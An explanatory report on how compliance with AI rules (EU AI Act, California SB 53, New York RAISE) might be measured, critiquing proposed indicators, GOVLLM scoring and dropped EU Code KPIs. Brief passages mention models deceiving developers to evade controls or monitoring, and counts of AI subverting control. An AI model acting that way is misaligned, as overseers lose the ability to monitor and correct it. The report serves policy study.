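# Measuring compliance with AI regulation: proposed indicators and why they are hard to use

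## What does it mean to measure compliance with AI rules?

Measuring compliance with AI regulation means using indicators, which are defined quantities or yes/no findings, to judge whether the companies that build and use AI follow the rules that apply to them. Most of the proposed indicators are familiar from other regulated industries. They include the share of firms that meet a rule (the compliance rate), the number of harmful incidents, the time a firm takes to respond to an incident, and the number of audits a firm undergoes. An indicator chosen to track a stated objective, often with a target value, is called a key performance indicator (KPI).

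Measuring compliance with AI rules is a new practice because the rules are new. The European Union's duties for makers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, and California's duties for developers of the largest models took effect in January 2026.

### The rules as they stand in December 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie chatbots and AI agents. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties of these models' providers began on 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that every provider must document certain information about its models, adopt a copyright policy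 and publish a summary of the content used for training, and that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine providers during the first year. It can now do both, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

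Another large part of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include uses in education, biometrics and migration as well as AI inside physical products, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Nobody can breach these duties yet, so any figure for "compliance with the AI Act" in 2026 leaves them out.

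The Code of Practice is a voluntary code that accompanies the Act and is meant for providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. However, the Omnibus's recitals note that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a provider that signs can still be in breach. Early drafts of the Code included key performance indicators (KPIs), but the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out.

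In the United States, the main rules come from two states. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to the full text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy (*SB 53*), the law applies to "frontier models", meaning general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish and comply with a safety framework, which is its written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must also issue a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state by a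 legal deadline. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the final version brings the law closer to California's and gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. Davis Polk, another law firm, adds that the state's Attorney General will also enforce certain obligations.

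### Three questions behind one number

Suppose the Commission announced that 95 percent of providers had published the training-content summary that the AI Act requires. This hypothetical figure would be direct evidence only of whether firms did what the rule requires, though people might also take it to show that the rule changed how firms behave and that their AI is now safer. It might overstate even compliance, because the Act calls for a "sufficiently detailed" summary. Anyone can see whether a summary exists, but deciding whether it is detailed enough takes judgment.

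A compliance rate can't show whether a rule changed conduct, because it doesn't measure what would have happened without the rule. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. If every large developer has a framework on its website in 2026, most of them were probably publishing one anyway. If the law has an effect, it would be that laggards published for the first time, that the documents became fuller, or that developers took their own promises more seriously now that breaking them carries a penalty. To find such an effect, a researcher would have to compare conduct before and after January 2026, but the results would be hard to interpret because the EU's duties had begun only five months earlier and bind many of the same companies.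 The EU's staggered start creates a similar difficulty, since a change after August 2026 might reflect the threat of fines but could not show what the duties alone had achieved in the year before.

Measuring compliance does not directly measure whether AI is safer. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 described the bill as "very light-touch", with transparency as its means of ensuring safety and accountability. The law is based on the theory that developers will take more care if others can see what they do. The legislators were cautious, writing that collective safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care. The theory may well be right, but counting published documents does not test it. Because the law holds each developer to a framework it writes itself, a developer that misses one of its demanding risk thresholds is in breach, even though it may be operating more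 safely than one that fully complies with lax thresholds. A firm that contains a dangerous incident within an hour but files its report late has also broken the rule, without making anyone less safe.

Regulators sometimes ask these questions separately. In November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The first question is about incidents and the last is about the companies' conduct, but neither answer would establish whether a company had breached a duty, because that requires a legal finding.

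### Activities, outcomes and stand-ins

An activity indicator tracks what a firm or regulator does, such as how many tests for hacking ability a developer runs before releasing a model. An outcome indicator tracks what happens in the world, such as how often intruders steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Activities are easier to count, and it is fair to hold a firm accountable for them because it controls them. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about, but the worst ones are rare, and outcomes also depend on factors other than one firm's compliance, such as how many skilled thieves are trying to steal the weights.

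Much of what people want to know is hard to measure directly, so they use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Signatures on the Code of Practice are an obvious proxy for providers' compliance with the AI Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted 29 signatories in February 2026; xAI had signed one chapter and Meta none. Signatures can overstate compliance, because signatories may not do what they promised. They can also understate it, because the Code is voluntary and a provider that hasn't signed, such as Meta, is still bound by the Act and may comply by other means.

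Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. The 2024 text of the *EU AI Act*, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A yearly count of serious incidents can be accurate and still be a poor measure of risk in this sense. It ignores severity, because one person's grave injury and a lasting breakdown of a power grid would each add one to the total. It is also a poor measure of probability if nobody knows how much people used the systems that year.

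Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Under SB 53, one type of "critical safety incident" occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke deception, deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Two competent engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether an episode meets that standard. A company's incident count might then rise because it hired a stricter reviewer, even though its models had not changed. A reliable measure may also lack validity. Any two clerks will agree on whether a safety framework is on a company's website, but the framework may not reduce risk.

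### What a usable indicator needs

"Compliance with SB 53" is too vague to measure. A measure such as "the share of new frontier models in 2026 that came with the required transparency report" is more specific, but two people would still have to agree on five things before they could expect to calculate the same answer.

| Part | What it settles | For the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | What counts as meeting the rule | The developer publishes the report before or at the moment it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
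| Denominator | Out of how many cases | Every such deployment during the year |
| Data source | Where the facts come from | Developers' websites, including longer documents that contain the same information |
| Assessor | Who decides | The developer, the Attorney General or an outside reader |
| Rule for borderline cases | How to treat doubtful ones | For example, whether a report with a blacked-out risk summary counts |

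A compliance rate depends on what is counted in the denominator, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the developer itself determines when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. If a company ships ten updates, judges four of them substantial and publishes four reports, its compliance rate is 100 percent. An outside reader who considers eight of the updates substantial would calculate a rate of 50 percent. Models used only inside the company are left out of the calculation because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For incidents, the right denominator is usually exposure, meaning the amount of use during which an incident could have occurred, such as the number of tasks that AI agents ran.

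Definitions of an incident vary between laws, and sometimes within one. Under the AI Act, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, so a hiring system that unlawfully discriminates could qualify. It would not qualify under California's SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. A model that deceives its developer's monitors without hurting anyone can count under SB 53 but would fall outside the AI Act's definition, which requires actual harm, disruption or infringement. SB 53 also defines its own term in two ways. For incident reporting, theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the chapter on whistleblowers also counts damage to property. A total of "AI incidents" across these definitions would have no clear meaning.

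Data sources differ in who can check them. When Axios looked at how companies were complying with the AI Act in August 2026, OpenAI pointed to the training-data summaries it publishes, which anyone can read. Microsoft's compliance involved changes to internal governance and risk management, which outsiders have to take on trust. The choice of assessor matters most in cases like Microsoft's. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarized, The Future Society and other civil-society groups complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

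An assessor needs a rule for borderline cases, or they end up making one case by case. For example, SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow. An assessor could reasonably count a redacted report as compliant, count it as a failure, or put it in a separate category, but they should choose beforehand and treat every developer the same way.

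### Who wants the figures

Company boards want compliance indicators because directors answer for the consequences of breaking the rules. Besides imposing fines, SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, so directors need to know whether the company is complying before it makes public claims about its compliance. The law also gives them some relevant information. At least once a quarter, officers and directors must receive the concerns that staff have raised through the company's anonymous channel, along with the company's responses, though a complaint is not shared with the person it accuses.

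Regulators need to decide where to investigate. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has opened one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. The number of reports can generate leads, but it is a poor way to compare firms because a company with more users or bolder employees will attract more of them. The Omnibus also gives the Commission and the AI Board a broader task, to "regularly monitor and evaluate" whether participants in the codes of practice achieve the codes' objectives. That is hard to do without some kind of indicator, but the Code has no key performance indicators.

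Legislators have to decide whether to keep, amend or repeal a law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) lists efficiency, effectiveness in reaching its objectives, relevance, coherence and value added as the tests for evaluating the AI Act, and a compliance rate helps with only some of these. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report for the Legislature and the governor with anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. The statute does not require either report to include how many models were in use or how heavily people used them.

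Outside researchers, who want to compare companies and check the regulators' accounts, are in the weakest position of the four groups. SB 53 exempts individual incident reports, developers' assessments of risk from internal use and employees' disclosures from California's public-records law, on the ground that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A researcher who doubts one of the yearly totals will not be able to request the underlying reports and recount them.

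## Which indicators have been proposed, and who would use them?

Most of the proposed indicators depend on records that only the regulated firm holds. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for groups of organizations that build and use AI together, lists about twenty KPIs, very few of which an outsider could calculate. They range from the share of high-risk systems that meet every legal requirement to the share of employees who have finished ethics training. Managers would use them to assess their own organization, and an audit body would use them to check the group's members.

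Other proposals are for different users. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) offers metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects on oversight. The metrics are for companies that write safety frameworks, policymakers who draft reporting requirements, and researchers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on sources such as legal databases, official incident reports and the "system cards" in which developers describe their models. Some of its indicators, such as the certifications that domestic organizations have obtained, describe a country rather than a firm.

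Two public bodies have also named indicators. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal for the AI Act, lists indicators for judging whether the law works. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions response times among its safety metrics. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, to score a system's answers while people are using it.

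Some of these works name an indicator without giving a formula. In those cases the table has the simplest formula that fits the name.

| Family | Formula | Data needed | Who holds the data | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | High-risk systems that met every requirement before deployment ÷ all high-risk systems deployed | Checklists or certificates, and a full list of systems | Firms and certifiers | *SCOR* |
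| Compliance score | Weighted average of a system's scores on each duty | The system's answers and a judgment of each | The firm running the system | Dussert |
| Timeliness | Average months from a new rule to the firm's adapting to it | Dates of internal changes | Firms | *SCOR* |
| Timeliness | Time from an AI system's failure to the firm's response | Incident logs | Firms | NIST |
| Audits and tests | Systems that outsiders audited this year ÷ all systems | Audit records and a full list of systems | Firms and auditors | *SCOR* |
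| Resources spent | Computing power used for one purpose, such as safety research ÷ all computing power used | Usage records | Developers; outsiders can estimate | *Measuring AI R&D Automation* |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Attacks blocked ÷ attacks tried when testers set out to make a model misbehave | Test results | Developers and government safety institutes | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* |
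| Harm | Serious incidents ÷ AI applications deployed | Incident reports and a count of applications | National authorities | European Commission |

The compliance rate in *SCOR* classes each system as either compliant or not. This is strict, since a hiring system with one missing document fails just like a system whose maker ignored the law, but it doesn't show how far the failing systems are from compliance. Another of the framework's KPIs, the "regulatory incident rate", is a yearly count of violations, fines and sanctions rather than a rate. Its ideal value is zero, but it would also be zero in a country whose regulator never opened a case.

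The indicators that would reveal most about safeguards tend to be the hardest to produce. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies tracking their oversight of AI start with three feasible measures: their use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how their researchers spend their time, and what their AI systems have permission to do. Counting incidents in which an AI system subverts control takes more effort, and assessing in retrospect how effective oversight was takes the most. Outsiders could start by using public sources to estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power. Those two figures describe a developer's resources, which can grow without any improvement in its legal compliance.

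### The Commission's list of 2021

The European Commission drew up a list of indicators, which it called provisional, before the AI Act became law. The last section of its April 2021 impact assessment describes how the Commission would monitor the Act and publish an evaluation five years after the Act began to apply.

| Objective | Indicators | Where the data stood in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are safe and respect rights | Serious incidents and breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, twice a year | Depended on a reporting duty that the law would create |
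| Better governance and enforcement | Recalls and withdrawals of AI systems, twice a year | Depended on a reporting duty that the law would create |
| Investment and innovation | AI investment in the EU and in each member state; share of companies, and of small and medium-sized companies, using AI; projects from supervised trial schemes that reach the market; smaller companies seeking advice on AI at innovation hubs and test facilities | The Commission had surveyed the use of AI in spring 2020 |
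| A single market | Level of trust in AI; number of national laws that would fragment the market | The Commission and its AI Watch service were to supply the figures |

Six of the ten indicators are about investment and the use of AI, and none is a compliance rate. The two closest to the law's protective aims, incidents and recalls, needed data that nobody was yet collecting in this form. Providers would have to report both to national authorities, which would investigate and pass the information to a European board. Because the reporting would start with the law, there would be no earlier figures for comparison.

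The Commission wanted incidents and recalls broken down by field, such as recruitment, and calculated in three ways: as a total, as a share of applications deployed, and as a "share of citizens concerned". The choice of measure matters in a growing market. If authorities record 40 incidents among 2,000 applications in one year and 60 among 6,000 the next, the total rises by half, while the share of applications falls from 2 percent to 1 percent.

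But calculating the rate requires a reliable count of applications, which did not exist either. The Commission planned a public database of high-risk systems, but only for stand-alone applications that mainly affect fundamental rights, so it would exclude AI inside a machine or a medical device. Entries would describe the system and its conformity assessment (the check that it meets the requirements), which would not obviously show how many people it affects. The third calculation is also ambiguous, because it could mean incidents divided by the number of people whom the applications affect, or the share of those people who suffered an incident. The two figures would be very different if one failure in a widely used benefits system harmed many people.

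The Commission used recalls to measure whether governance and enforcement had improved, and classed them as a "negative indicator", meaning that a lower number is better. A recall does mean that a faulty product reached the market, but it can also mean that an authority found the fault and acted. A regulator that hired inspectors and removed dangerous systems would therefore score worse on this indicator than one that inspected nothing.

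The list has no indicator specific to general-purpose models. The Code of Practice's drafters later wrote KPIs for these models but then dropped them.

### Standards that leave the choice to the firm

The main standards don't give compliance managers a list of metrics. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its full text unchanged. Clause 9.1 requires the organization to determine what it needs to monitor and measure, which methods will give valid results, when to measure, and when to analyse the results. The organization must also keep evidence of the results and evaluate how well its management system performs. The clause sets no metrics or target values. An earlier clause requires AI objectives to be measurable, but only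 "if practicable".

The standard defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results. A firm with modest plans can therefore look better than one with demanding plans, as with the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves under SB 53. Internal audits do not solve this, because they test whether the organization follows the standard and its own requirements.

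The firm's own leaders are the main users of these figures. Top management must review the system at planned intervals, and the review must cover trends in failures to conform, measurement results and audit results. The clauses on measurement and review do not require the firm to send anything to a regulator.

The NIST framework gives firms a little more direction. Under "measure", one of its four groups of recommended activities, firms select metrics for the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant. They should document any risk that they will not or cannot measure, which lets readers see the gaps. They should also reassess the metrics regularly and involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. For safety, NIST says metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and response times when a system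 fails. It does not specify how fast a response should be, and the acceptable level of remaining risk depends on a tolerance that each organization sets.

It makes sense for ISO/IEC 42001 to let organizations choose their own metrics, because the standard is meant for organizations of any size and type. A hospital that uses AI to read scans has little reason to track the same errors as a shop that uses it to recommend shoes. However, this means two firms can both follow the standard and produce figures that nobody can compare. An auditor can check that each firm chose metrics and kept records, but this only shows whether the firm followed the process. If a government counted the firms certified to the standard, the total would include firms that measure very different things.

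NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework's web page notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing its references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. A separate NIST draft on testing still leaves choices to firms. It gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations in place of one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

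### Scoring compliance from a running system

Dussert objects to having an auditor assess compliance only once. A chatbot that passed its assessment in January may give unlawful answers in June because its users have started asking questions that nobody anticipated. The AI Act itself requires continuous risk management for high-risk systems. Dussert's alternative is GOVLLM, open-source software that scores language models' answers as they are produced.

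The operator (the organization that runs the system) first chooses which duties to track, such as transparency, data protection and human oversight. It gives each duty a minimum score and a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. When a model answers a user, other language models act as judges. Each judge scores the answer on its assigned duties, from 0 (unmet) to 1 (fully met). In Dussert's tests, the judges answered four yes/no questions for each duty. One was whether an answer about health, law or money encouraged the user to verify the information or consult a professional.

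The software then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

*S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ*

Here *w* is the weight of a duty, *s* is the score on it and *n* is the number of duties. The software can use accumulated scores to decide which model should handle a type of task, whereas most systems would choose by quality, cost or speed. A model whose scores fall too far goes into quarantine, and a human must approve any new model before it enters service.

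Suppose three duties have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that meets the first two completely and the third not at all scores 1, 1 and 0, so its total is (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.8. If the third duty is data protection, the model could leak personal data in every answer and still total 0.8. A model that scored 0.8 on each duty would have the same total but quite different faults.

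The software excludes any model that scores below the minimum for any duty, whatever its total. A minimum of 0.6 for data protection would therefore exclude the first model, which scores 0 on that duty. But Dussert lets the operator choose any minimum from 0 to 1, and a minimum of 0 would let this model through. Even if the software excludes the model, its total is still 0.8, and a board member or regulator who saw only that number would not know that the model had failed a duty outright.

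Averaging can also hide failures over time. If the score on a duty is an average over many answers, a model that leaks personal data in one answer out of twenty could score 0.95 and meet almost any minimum, even though nineteen lawful answers do not legally excuse an unlawful one.

Dussert also wants to use disagreement between judges. When several judges score the same answer, the software calculates the variance of their totals (the average squared distance from the mean) and refers the answer to a human if the variance reaches a set limit. This is a sensible way to find legal grey areas, which a majority vote would hide. However, comparing totals can miss disagreements about individual duties. If two duties have equal weight, one judge might fail the answer only on the first and another only on the second. Both would give a total of 0.5, so the variance would be zero even though they disagree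 on both duties. The variance is also unavailable in ordinary operation, where each judge scores only its own duties, but a separate mode has all the judges assess the same answer.

All of this depends on the judges being right, and in Dussert's tests they were often wrong. Four small models running on a laptop judged 49 example answers that Dussert had labelled. Averaged over three orderings of the questions, their agreement with the labels ranged from 51.5 to 69.1 percent, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing on yes/no questions. Changing the order of the questions cut the best judge's agreement on data protection from 77.5 to 52.5 percent. Some judges correctly described a violation in their reasons and then marked the answer as compliant. A minimum score doesn't protect against that error, because the failed duty receives a passing score.

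Assigning each duty to the judge that was best at it raised agreement to 72.6 percent, but Dussert picked those judges using the same 49 examples, so the figure is probably too high. The sample is small, and no outside expert checked the labels. The results also provide little evidence of how well the far larger models of late 2026 would judge. Dussert accepts that the score is a statistical estimate and should not replace a formal legal audit where the stakes are high.

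Even with better judges, testing a chatbot's answers would cover only part of the law, because the answers do not show whether its maker documented the training data or gave staff a way to intervene. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that an automated inspector needs information about every aspect of a system that bears on compliance, including its data, oversight mechanisms and intended use, and a way to verify information from untrusted suppliers. If any of this is missing, the inspector may declare an unlawful system compliant, which they regard as an especially serious error because nobody then repairs the system.

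They also reject a single overall score. In their design, a second program repairs the faults that the inspector finds, and a score of 0.8 would not show which faults to repair. The inspector should instead identify the provision breached and, for example, the dataset at fault. This detail would also help a human compliance officer. A regulator or auditor could run the inspector while the developer ran the repair program. Outsiders could then check the developer without full access to its system, though the findings might be less detailed.

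Marino and Lane have not built such an inspector. They propose testing future ones on complete copies of AI systems that human experts have labelled compliant or non-compliant. These labels may be hard to produce. Critics they cite point out that concepts such as bias and interpretability have no agreed benchmarks, and if experts cannot agree on whether a system complies, there is no correct answer to test the inspector against.

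## Why did the EU draft indicators for general-purpose AI and then drop them?

The AI Act allowed for key performance indicators (KPIs) for general-purpose models but did not require them. Article 56 of the Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, tells the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes of practice that contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". The AI Office should also aim to have participants report regularly on their actions and the results, measured against those KPIs, again "as appropriate". This wording allowed a code with many KPIs or with none, and the Code of Practice went through versions of both kinds.

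The AI Office gave the drafting to independent experts who chaired four working groups, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Their *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November 2024, placed KPIs at the bottom of a hierarchy, below the measures, where they would provide evidence that a provider had carried the measures out. The chairs wrote that where KPIs were missing, this was "not a final decision" but the result of too little time. They said future KPIs should be specific, hard to circumvent and free of unnecessary proxies. The official *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) repeated the question "What KPI would you add for this measure?" under many of the measures.

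Written feedback closed on 28 November and the next draft appeared on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks to deal with 354 submissions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contains 65 KPIs, of which 16 concern copyright. The other 49 apply only to providers of models "with systemic risk". These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that they include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Twenty-five of the 65 KPIs have a numerical target, usually a percentage. The chairs called the KPIs preliminary and expected to add detail later. The draft shows signs of haste, such as a security KPI that appears twice, under two different measures.

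The chairs removed all the KPIs in March 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version, and the Code published on 10 July 2025 has none.

### What six of the KPIs would have measured

Almost all the KPIs in the second draft were activity indicators. The copyright KPIs mostly measured whether a document, a contact point or a clause in the terms of use existed. Many of the others concerned two documents that the provider writes itself: its safety framework and the Model Report, which explains how the provider assessed each model's risks and why it decided to release the model.

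For most KPIs, the draft did not say who would make the judgment, so the fourth column below lists whoever would have been in a position to make it.

| KPI | What it measured | Target | Who could judge | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Share of commitments 6 to 21 that have procedures in the safety framework | 100% | Anyone with the full framework | Whether the procedures are any good, or whether staff follow them |
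| 10.2.1 | Share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that are state of the art | 80% | The provider, then the AI Office | Dangers that only newer and rougher tests pick up |
| 10.3.1 | Share of evaluations with high internal and external validity | 75% | The provider, then the AI Office | Which risks the weaker quarter covers |
| 10.4.1 | Engineering hours spent on bringing out a model's abilities in tests, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | The provider, which has the time records | What the hours achieved |
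| 15.2 | Whether the assessments of the framework come out positive | Yes | The provider's staff or an outside party | Problems that the assessors had reason not to find |
| 16.2.3 | Time that outside assessors wait for access to a released model | 30 days | The provider and the assessors | How deep the access goes |

KPI 4.1.1 was the easiest to calculate. It covered sixteen commitments (6 to 21), so a framework with procedures for fifteen of them would have scored 94 percent, whether the missing procedure was for whistleblowers or for protecting the model's weights. A vague paragraph would have counted as much as a procedure that staff had rehearsed. KPI 4.3.1 measured the share of risk tiers (the levels of danger that a provider defines for each risk) for which the provider's framework either described safeguards or acknowledged that none existed yet. The drafters presumably wanted to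 reward candour, but a provider could have reached the 100 percent target by admitting that it had no safeguards at any tier.

KPI 10.3.1 used the terms "internal validity" and "external validity". An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the test itself, for instance because the sample was large enough and the model had not seen the answers in training, and external validity if the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The draft listed ways to show both but did not say how much of either was "high", so two careful reviewers could score the same Model Report at 60 and 90 percent. The KPI also gave every evaluation equal weight. A provider with twenty evaluations could meet the target even if five were weak, and those five could be its tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons.

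KPI 10.4.1 drew the most specific criticism. It concerned "elicitation", the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Without enough of this work, a model may do badly on a test of dangerous abilities even though it has them. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought big companies could comply with most of the draft by adding no more than three employees, and named this KPI as the main exception. Brundage's *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* pointed out that a company's largest non-safety project may be its next frontier model, with dozens or even hundreds of people working on it. Spending 75 percent as many hours on elicitation as on that project would mean nearly doubling the engineering staff or drastically cutting other work. Brundage recommended scrapping the KPI.

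Loose wording may have been part of the problem. Under the measure behind the KPI, providers were to roughly match the *elicitation* effort in their leading non-safety research projects, but the KPI can be read as a comparison with the whole project. Suppose the largest project takes 100,000 engineering hours, including 5,000 on elicitation. A 75% target is then 3,750 hours if the comparison is with elicitation alone, and 75,000 if it is with the whole project. Neither version measures whether the testers found what the model could do. If the comparison is with the whole project, a company could also lower its target by splitting its largest project in two on paper.

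KPI 15.2 required a provider's assessments of its own framework to "yield a positive result". The provider's own staff could carry out both assessments, one of whether the framework was adequate and one of whether the provider had followed it. The chairs explained that the adequacy assessment was meant to help signatories find out where their practices fell short, but a team that did this well would have made its employer miss the KPI. Brundage expected many honest assessments to be mixed, and worried that the KPI would slightly bias the process even if nobody meant harm. The suggested fix was to require a "generally positive" result, perhaps with a scoring guide. KPI 15.3 was better designed because it measured whether the provider had dealt with the concerns an assessment raised, so a firm could find faults and still meet it.

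The word "access" in 16.2.3 was ambiguous. Anyone can already use a model on the market, as Brundage noted, so the KPI added nothing if ordinary use was enough. Deeper access, such as the ability to switch off safeguards or inspect the model's internal workings, would require the company to assign staff and agree terms. As written, a company that gave an assessor a standard account on the first day would pass, while one that arranged deep access on the thirty-fifth day would fail unless it could plead exceptional circumstances.

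Serious incidents had no KPI at all. Commitment 17 asked providers to look for them, investigate them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and it listed what a report should contain, including the start and end dates and the root cause. The drafters attached no count, rate or time limit to any of this. Elsewhere in the second draft they warned that a missing KPI might only mean that they had run out of time, so the gap was not necessarily deliberate. It still meant that 65 KPIs included none for the outcome that the public would probably ask about first. (The final Code does set deadlines for incident reports.)

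### How a provider could pass with less evidence

KPI 10.2.1 measured the share of a Model Report's evaluations for the highest risk tier that were state of the art, with a target of 80 percent. Requiring good science looks sensible, but the indicator's arithmetic is a problem.

Suppose a provider reports ten evaluations of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Six use the best established methods. The other four are exploratory, meaning the testers are trying new ways to look for abilities nobody has measured. The provider scores 60 percent (6 ÷ 10) and misses the target.

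The provider can reach the 80 percent threshold in two ways. It can keep all four exploratory evaluations and run ten more state-of-the-art ones, which brings the score to 16 ÷ 20 = 80 percent. Or it can leave three of the exploratory evaluations out of the report, which raises the score to 6 ÷ 7 = 86 percent. The second option makes the model no safer and gives the AI Office seven pieces of evidence instead of ten. If one of the omitted tests was the only one to hint at a new danger, the provider has improved its score by hiding that result.

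The provider need not be acting in bad faith. Exploratory tests are often unreliable, and the drafters wanted companies to concentrate on evaluations that give a strong signal. But Measure 10.7 also called for providers to look beyond known abilities, and its KPI set a target of 10 percent of all research hours for exploratory safety research at larger companies. A company could have met both targets by doing the exploratory research and leaving it out of the Model Report. That would serve regulators badly, because they rely on the report to learn what the company found.

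Setting a minimum number of evaluations would have avoided this. If the KPI had required, say, six state-of-the-art evaluations for each of the gravest risks, adding an exploratory one could not have lowered the score. The drafters used this form in KPI 10.1.1, where they asked for an average of two kinds of evidence that do not depend on access to the model, such as records of past incidents.

But a minimum would not have settled what "state of the art" means. The second draft defined it as a method that the majority of AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do, tends to do or causes. Nobody polls these researchers, and the draft did not specify who belongs to the group. The comparison also had to take account of methods that companies keep to themselves, which an outside reader cannot know about. The draft ruled out "saturated" benchmarks, on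 which models already score so well that the results are uninformative, and it let the AI Office list methods that lacked rigour. For other methods, the provider would decide how to class its own tests, and the AI Office could dispute this only after reading about each one. By then, the official would already have judged the evidence, so the percentage would add little.

### What companies and their critics said

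A group of model providers went through the second draft KPI by KPI in a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They asked the chairs to delete 15.4, under which an external auditor would assess the framework or the provider's adherence to it and reach a positive result. They also asked to delete 15.5, which required a framework comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of providers with similar risks. They wanted the framework assessed yearly instead of every six months. The KPIs also set targets for re-running evaluations every six months, 100 percent at the highest risk tier and 50 percent at lower ones. The providers proposed re-running them after material changes instead.

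The providers' request to remove 15.4 and 15.5 entirely is telling, because those two KPIs depended less than most on a company's opinion of itself. One relied on an auditor and the other on a comparison with rivals. The same paper called the proposed access for outside evaluators "a red line", citing security and intellectual property, and argued that external access should be limited to the interface customers use. However, neither 15.4 nor 15.5 was well designed. An auditor whose client needs a positive result faces the same pressure as the client's own staff, and a company's framework can be comparable to its rivals' because they are all weak.

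The providers also had a legal objection to KPI 2.4.1, which asked companies to document how they had ensured lawful access to copyrighted material. They argued that this reversed the burden of proof, because a developer would have to show in advance that it had not infringed copyright, when normally the person alleging infringement has to prove it. A better formula would not have resolved this disagreement, because it is about what the law should require.

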